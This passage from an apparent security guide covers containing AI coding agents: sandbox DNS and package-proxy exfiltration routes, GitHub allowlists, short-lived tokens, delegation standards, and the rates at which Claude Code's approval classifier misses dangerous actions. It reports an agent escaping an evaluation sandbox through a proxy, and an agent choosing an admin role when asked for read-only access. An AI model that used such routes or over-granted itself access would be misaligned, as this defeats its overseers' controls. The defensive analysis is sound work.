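These checks don't cover tools that run outside the virtual machine. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its egress controls. Anthropic, however, lists a network allowlist among the controls on its host tools, so administrators should test which destinations those tools can reach in their own version.

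### Name lookup as a separate exit

A domain filter on web connections doesn't restrict DNS lookups unless someone applies it to them too. Those lookups can carry data, as researchers showed with AgentCore's supposedly isolated network mode.

From version 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0, Docker Sandboxes checked HTTP and HTTPS traffic against the allowlist but didn't check DNS lookups. Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), published on 18 June, explains that whenever a sandbox had internet access, its resolver forwarded any name to the host's resolver without checking the policy. Code in the sandbox could therefore send data to a domain that the user had never allowed. The flaw scored 5.7 out of 10 for severity. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

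The resolver lacked a rule requiring it to refuse any name the network policy denies. Docker added the rule but exempted names that refer to the same machine, such as localhost, because some browser logins need them.

An older version of Docker's *Default security posture* said that the sandbox blocked UDP "including DNS". That may have been true of lookups sent straight to an outside server, but the sandbox's own resolver still provided a route out of the sandbox. Each protocol needs its own check. Docker (2026) also records a flaw that lifted the block on ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, when Docker's background service restarted. Version 0.33.0 fixed that as well. Docker now sends all outgoing TCP connections through its host proxy, leaves UDP off by default and blocks ICMP.

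Other providers' firewalls can also allow DNS traffic by default. When a customer allows a domain in E2B, the firewall also opens all traffic to Google's public DNS resolver, and a rule denying that address doesn't close it. The customer can substitute a private resolver or permit none. Allowed domains still work without a resolver if the customer lists them in a file in the sandbox, because E2B's firewall reads the domain name in each request and makes the connection itself. In Vercel's firewall, a policy that allows only address ranges leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, even if all the ranges are private.

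### Package proxies and other intermediaries

Many companies run a package proxy, a server that downloads software packages from public registries and keeps copies for the company's computers. The proxy needs an internet connection and often a login for private registries. Allowlisting the proxy seems safer than allowing access to the open internet, but an agent that can misuse the proxy gains some of the proxy's access while contacting only an approved destination.

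In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped an evaluation sandbox by exploiting flaws in a package proxy on its allowlist. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes four recommendations based on the incident, and these also apply to build servers and hosted sandboxes.

GitLab first recommends blocking every route on the proxy that a build client never uses, such as those for administration, configuration and renewing tokens. A client that only downloads packages still works, but can no longer reach a flaw in a blocked route. GitLab also recommends limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves, because anyone who controls the proxy can connect to whatever it can.

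The proxy's traffic is worth monitoring because normal use varies little. It consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so a long connection, a large outward transfer, a run of requests for missing packages or any call to an administrative route should raise an alert. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet, since an attacker who takes over the workload can reach the service too. Such a service therefore needs prompt security updates and proper logins, even though no outsider can connect to it directly.

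Limiting the proxy's connections is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it still helps after the agent has found a flaw nobody knew about. A firewall outside the proxy should enforce the limit, because an agent that compromises the proxy could change rules inside it, just as an agent with root in a guest can change the guest's rules.

### An allowlist for the failing test

The agent repairing the test needs access to a model service, a package registry and GitHub. GitHub serves Git traffic and its API from different hosts, so the list of allowed hosts has four entries.

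| Destination | Methods | Paths | Account | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | POST | Model calls, but not file storage | The developer's, through the broker | Model calls at the developer's expense |
| Package registry | GET and HEAD | Package information and downloads | None | Installing a malicious package |
| github.com | GET and POST | Git downloads and uploads for one repository | The developer's, through the broker | Any push to that repository that the token permits |
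| api.github.com | POST | Creating pull requests in that repository | The developer's, through the broker | A pull request containing any text the agent can read |

For calls to the model service, the account used matters as much as the path. A broker that overwrites the login header replaces an outsider's key with the developer's, but the filter must also reject any other header the service accepts as a login. If the service can fetch web pages during a model call, the developer should disable that feature too, because a permitted call may include a fetch request in its body.

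The developer can give the agent read-only access to the registry. Publishing to npm uses PUT, so a read-only rule would stop an agent from publishing with a registry token it had found. The developer can also allow access to the registry during installation and block it before the agent starts work. Modal and Vercel both allow this change without restarting the sandbox, and Modal cuts any open connection that the new policy forbids. If the repair later needs another package, the developer has to allow access again.

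Filtering by HTTP method alone is not enough for GitHub. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates a read-only rule for api.github.com, under which OpenShell passes a GET request and refuses a POST that would create an issue. The read-only option in Docker's *Organization network access policies* selects GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. On github.com, that option would break ordinary downloads, because Git uses POST to fetch commits as well as to push them. The filter can instead distinguish fetches from pushes by their paths, which also include the repository's name. GitHub's GraphQL interface uses a single path for reads and writes, so the developer should leave it off the allowlist and have the agent create the pull request through the REST interface.

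Narrow rules work only if no broader rule overrides them. The Balanced preset in Docker's *Local policy* already allows AI services, package managers and code hosts. According to Docker's *Policy concepts*, a rule that allows a whole host permits every method and path there, so adding a rule for one repository would not limit access to that repository. The developer should start from the Locked Down preset, which does not include these permissions. An agent's kit can still include a rule that allows the whole model service, in which case the developer has to deny the file-storage path. SSH traffic has no method or path to check, so the developer should also keep SSH connections to GitHub blocked. According to Docker's *sbx policy allow network*, Docker's cloud sandboxes do not support method and path rules.

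Vercel's rules have a similar problem. If a rule adds a credential only on certain paths, requests to other paths still reach the service, without the developer's credential but with any that the agent has supplied. PromptArmor used the same opening in Cowork. Vercel's documentation recommends a final rule that rejects every request the earlier rules did not match.

The developer may not know all the necessary paths beforehand. OpenShell has an audit mode that records violations without blocking them, so a trial run can produce a draft list of paths to allow. The trial should use a harmless repository and test credentials, because audit mode lets every request through.

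Even a correct list that lets the agent push the repair would also let it push other data. If the repository is public, the agent could commit the database password or a passage from a private document, and anybody could read it on GitHub. The list would allow the request because its method, path and account are all permitted. A filter could search the upload for known secrets, but it would first have to unpack Git's compressed format, and private prose has no pattern to search for. The agent could also disclose the same information in the text of a pull request. To prevent both, the developer would have to leave GitHub off the list, then push the reviewed commits and open the pull request from the host.

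## Narrower tokens, delegated identity and approval

If GitHub stays on the allowlist, GitHub itself has to refuse the harmful requests that the network rules let through. Whether it does depends mostly on which repositories the token covers, which actions the token permits, and whether the token has expired.

### Scope, branch protection and expiry

GitHub's fine-grained tokens cover only the repositories the developer selects. They have separate read and write permissions for code, pull requests, workflow files and other parts of a repository. If the agent's token has no permission for workflow files, GitHub rejects any push that changes one.

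These permissions cannot confine the agent to one branch. A token that can write code can also delete branches and merge pull requests. GitHub can enforce branch protection rules on the main branch that require another person's review before a merge and block deletion and force pushes, which replace a branch's history. The rules apply whichever token the agent uses, but administrators can bypass them by default, so an agent with an administrator's token may be able to bypass them too.

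*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre. It advises organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. For privileged actions, it recommends issuing credentials only when the agent needs them. The task of fixing the failing test could use three such credentials.

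| Credential | What it permits | Lifetime | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Downloading code from one repository | The length of the job | The agent, through a broker |
| Write | Pushing a branch and opening a pull request there | A few minutes, once the repair is ready | The agent, through a broker |
| Deployment | Releasing merged code | One release | The build pipeline, after a person has approved the merge |

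With this arrangement, the agent cannot push anything while it is reading unfamiliar files. The protection is weaker than it looks, because the same agent later gets the write credential with any injected text still in its context. The deployment credential is the only one the agent can never access.

Expiry ends access automatically, whereas revocation depends on somebody noticing a problem. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the s1ngularity attack still worked a day later, long after a one-hour token would have expired. Revocation can also be slow to take effect. Some services look up each token in a central record and reject a revoked one at once. Others check the signature and expiry time inside the token, and unless they also check a list of revoked tokens, they accept a revoked one until it expires. ASD's ACSC warns of a similar delay in systems that check an agent's permissions only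 at start-up, and recommends checking them for each request.

A short token lifetime is little help if the agent can renew the token at any time, as code in AWS's AgentCore could. If the repair takes three hours, a broker outside the guest can fetch a new one-hour token twice and then refuse further renewals.

### Repository-hours and what they leave out

A rough measure of a stolen token's exposure multiplies the number of repositories it covers, n, by the hours for which it remains valid, t:

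E = n × t

If a thief copies the developer's token on its first day, E is 86,400 repository-hours. With a token valid for one hour on one repository, E is one repository-hour. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter lifetime. Cutting the lifetime to one hour but keeping access to all 40 repositories reduces E to 40 repository-hours, while limiting the 90-day token to one repository reduces it only to 2,160.

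This measure wrongly counts every hour as equally useful to the thief. The deletion of PocketOS's storage volume took nine seconds, so an hour is long enough for 400 such calls in a row. A thief could probably also copy all 40 repositories in that hour and keep the copies after the token expired.

Once a token lasts longer than the few seconds a call takes, the worst harm from a single call is

D = max h(a), for a ∈ A

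where A is the set of permitted actions and h(a) is the harm done by action a, after any recovery. Cutting the lifetime from 90 days to an hour divides E by 2,160 and leaves D unchanged. Removing the permission to delete a database can reduce D sharply without affecting E. So can a way to undo the action, like the 48-hour delay that Railway later added to deletions through its API. Developers should therefore choose the permitted actions first and the lifetime second, even though the lifetime accounts for most of the repository-hours.

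### Delegation from user to agent to sub-agent

OAuth is a common standard for letting a program use an online service without the user's password. An authorization server issues the program a token, which the service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another and became the internet standard RFC 8693.

A token exchange request contains a subject token, which represents the user, and may also contain an actor token, which represents the program acting for the user. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so it looks like one the user obtained directly. In delegation, the new token identifies the user in the "sub" field and the program in the "act" field.

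Suppose the developer has a token that covers 40 repositories. The agent loop sends this token and the agent's own token to the authorization server and requests access to one repository for an hour. The server returns a token with the developer in the "sub" field and the agent in the "act" field.

The agent then asks a sub-agent to find out why the test fails, and exchanges its own token for one that permits only reading and lasts ten minutes. The "sub" field still names the developer, the "act" field now names the sub-agent, and a second "act" field nested inside the first names the agent. If the sub-agent reads a planted instruction to push a change, the service refuses the push and can log which sub-agent tried it and for whom.

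The standard does not require each new token to permit less than the previous one, so the authorization server needs a policy that enforces that limit. The earlier names in a chain are for information only, so services should not base access decisions on them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges. It proposes six versions, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether the service can verify it cryptographically. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that different kinds of token have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom. Both documents are draft proposals, so a company that builds such a chain cannot assume that outside services will be able to process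 it.

ASD's ACSC recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that any delegation require approval, an expiry time and a record of each grant. Giving a sub-agent a narrower token restricts it only if it cannot read the agent's broader token. If the agent and sub-agent run in one sandbox with the broader token in an environment variable, the sub-agent can read that token and use it.

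### Proof of possession

Token exchange does not stop a thief from using a copied bearer token. Another standard, RFC 9449, defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. The program creates a key pair, and the authorization server links the public key to the token. With each request, the program sends the token and a short message signed with the private key. The message contains the request's method and address, the time, and a unique identifier that lets the service detect repeats. The service accepts the request only if the signature matches the public key linked to the token.

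*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this approach as a defence against many kinds of token theft. If the sub-agent sends its token to a stranger, they cannot use it without the private key. That key has to stay outside the guest, because an intruder who could read both the key and the token could copy them.

Neither DPoP nor a credential broker prevents misuse by the agent itself. With DPoP, an injected instruction can still make the agent send a correctly signed request, and the signed message does not cover the request's body.

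### Macaroons

Google researchers introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and computes a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a code that nobody can produce without the key. To add a caveat c₁, such as "read only", the holder uses the existing signature as the next key:

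s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The agent then gives the sub-agent the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀. The service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the request satisfies every caveat. To remove "read only", the sub-agent would need s₀, which it cannot work out from s₁. It can still add another caveat before passing the macaroon to another sub-agent. Each sub-agent can therefore narrow the authority it passes on but cannot widen it. Token exchange guarantees this only if the authorization server enforces it.

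Ordinary macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen copy for anything its caveats (the restrictions added to it) allow. They also don't automatically record who added each caveat, which makes them less useful for audit than a token with user and actor fields. The service must also support each caveat. If it has no caveat for branches, an agent cannot use the macaroon to limit a sub-agent to a single branch.

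| Method | What it prevents | What remains possible | Examples of current support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token with a narrow scope | Use after expiry or outside the scope | Any permitted action before expiry | GitHub and AWS |
| Token exchange with delegation | Actions that appear to come from the user alone | Copying the token, and misuse within its scope | Some authorization servers, though fewer support chains of agents |
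| DPoP | Use of a stolen token without its key | Harmful requests by the agent itself | Okta's login service and the social network Bluesky |
| Macaroon | Removal of restrictions by a later holder | Copying the token, and misuse within its caveats | PyPI, the Python package registry |

GitHub's API works with ordinary bearer tokens, so the developer in the example would combine a narrow token with a broker.

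### Whether an agent needs its own identity

Token exchange can distinguish the agent from its user only if the agent has its own identity. ASD's ACSC recommends building each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. It also recommends that organisations keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key not listed in it. Coding agents more often act as their user, because this works with existing accounts and requires no setup.

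Acting as the user has a security advantage, since the agent cannot exceed that person's permissions. ASD's ACSC illustrates the danger of giving an agent broader permissions than the user's with a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to files across the company's devices. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent becomes a confused deputy, deleting the logs because its own permissions allow it. Limiting it to the insider's permissions would have prevented the deletion, but would also have stopped it from installing the update.

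A combined identity is a better answer. The agent has its own permissions but uses them for a named person, and the service allows only

P = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

In the example, the insider has no right to delete the logs, so the agent could not delete them at the insider's request. The company could let the insider request updates without granting access to the logs. NIST favours this kind of arrangement, in which an agent has its own identifier, credentials and permissions but remains bound to the user or system that operates it. Anthropic also suggests the answer may be to blend the two identities.

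GitHub already supports all three arrangements. A personal access token acts as the developer. A GitHub App, which is an identity for a program, can act as itself or on behalf of a user.

| | The agent acts as the user | The agent acts only as itself | The agent acts for a named user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The user's, unless the token is narrower | The agent's, whoever makes the request | Only those that both have |
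| Audit | The log names the user | The log names the agent, and may omit the user | The log can name both |
| Revocation | Requires finding each token the agent holds, or suspending the user | The owner can disable the agent alone | The owner can withdraw either party's access |
| GitHub token | Personal access token | App installation token, valid for one hour | App user token, normally valid for eight hours |

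An agent with its own identity can keep its access after the reason for it has ended. If the developer leaves the company, closing their account does not necessarily disable an agent that acts only under its own identity. ASD's ACSC therefore advises organisations to regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. Logging agents under separate names does not by itself reveal misuse. In another of the ACSC's hypothetical cases, an attacker approves payments through a trusted procurement agent, and the log entries look legitimate because the agent normally approves payments.

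The agent's identity also affects branch protection, because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests. If the agent acts as the developer, GitHub treats the developer as the author, so a colleague has to review the change. If the agent has its own identity, the developer can approve its work, which satisfies a one-review rule although only one person has seen the code. To have a second person check the code, a team could require two reviews for agents' changes. A separate identity also lets the team apply stricter rules to the agent than to the developer, such as allowing it to push only to branches whose names begin with "agent/".

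Official work on the details is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft that NIST published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's approval, and whether that identity should last only for one task. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but has yet to publish a project description or a tested design.

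NIST plans to start with agents inside companies, where the company can control both the agent and the systems it uses. The problem is harder for consumer services, since NIST observes that when a person gives an agent their password, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the person.

### Approving every action

An agent with a narrow token and a clear identity can still take some actions that the user would not want. Claude Code's approval prompts were meant to catch these actions, but users accepted most of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of about 93%, and figures published in August 2026 put it at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users were careless.

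In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with the fatigue already seen among Claude Code's users.

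### How the automatic classifier decides

In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions. It does not review edits inside the project or file reads, so it would not stop the agent from reading a secret in an unprotected file. It does review shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of sub-agents. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a dangerous action and keeps text planted in a file from reaching the classifier directly.

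A fast check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reviews them. In Anthropic's tests on real cases, adding the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

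Delegation makes the user's intent harder to judge. The main agent's instructions look like the user's to the classifier monitoring a sub-agent, so every task appears authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the sub-agent receives it, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the sub-agent returns its results. This review can only add a warning, because the actions have already happened.

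If misses are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 overeager actions gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.17)²⁰ ≈ 97.6%

The 97.6% risk applies to 20 attempts to do something the user had not authorised, not to 20 ordinary commands, and those attempts would probably be spread over many sessions. Misses may also be correlated, since the classifier could misread the same remark several times. That would make at least one miss less likely but a run of misses more likely. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even at 9%, the chance of at least one miss in 20 would be about 85%.

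Other tests give very different rates. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, or 89%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions in an outside test of administrative tasks, some with vague instructions. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to catch than actions an agent takes because it interprets a vague request too broadly.

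Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the classifier, but users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

In the experiment, having a person check every action in addition to the classifier would have added almost nothing. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so their checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 of the 1,053.

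### Approval for rare, consequential actions

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so this is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous one. Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so approval requests must make the consequences clear as well as being less frequent.

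The service that receives a request is often best placed to tell the approver what it will do. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a web request, and a prompt showing its text might have meant little to a person asked to approve it. Railway, which received the request, could have asked whether to delete a production volume. A service can also require approval through a login that the agent cannot use, so the agent cannot approve its own request or skip the step.

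ASD's ACSC recommends human approval where mistakes are costly or hard to reverse, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Network connections are a poor fit for that list because installing one package can require dozens. NIST compares the resulting approval fatigue to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. The Australian-led guidance is more convincing in saying that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In one internal case, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but an agent with such poor judgement about permissions should not decide when to ask for approval.

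The main objection to rare approvals is that several harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. An approval at the end can catch some of these cases if it covers the combined result. In the failing-test example, the agent could read, edit, run tests and push to its own branch without a prompt. GitHub would refuse workflow changes and direct pushes to the main branch. A person would review the whole change before approving the merge, and would approve any deployment separately. These approvals would not stop the agent from sending data out earlier, so the network and file limits would still be necessary.

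The guidance goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In practice, agents already do riskier work. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, because the work is valuable enough to justify the risk if the damage can be bounded. But it still tells Claude Code users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems.
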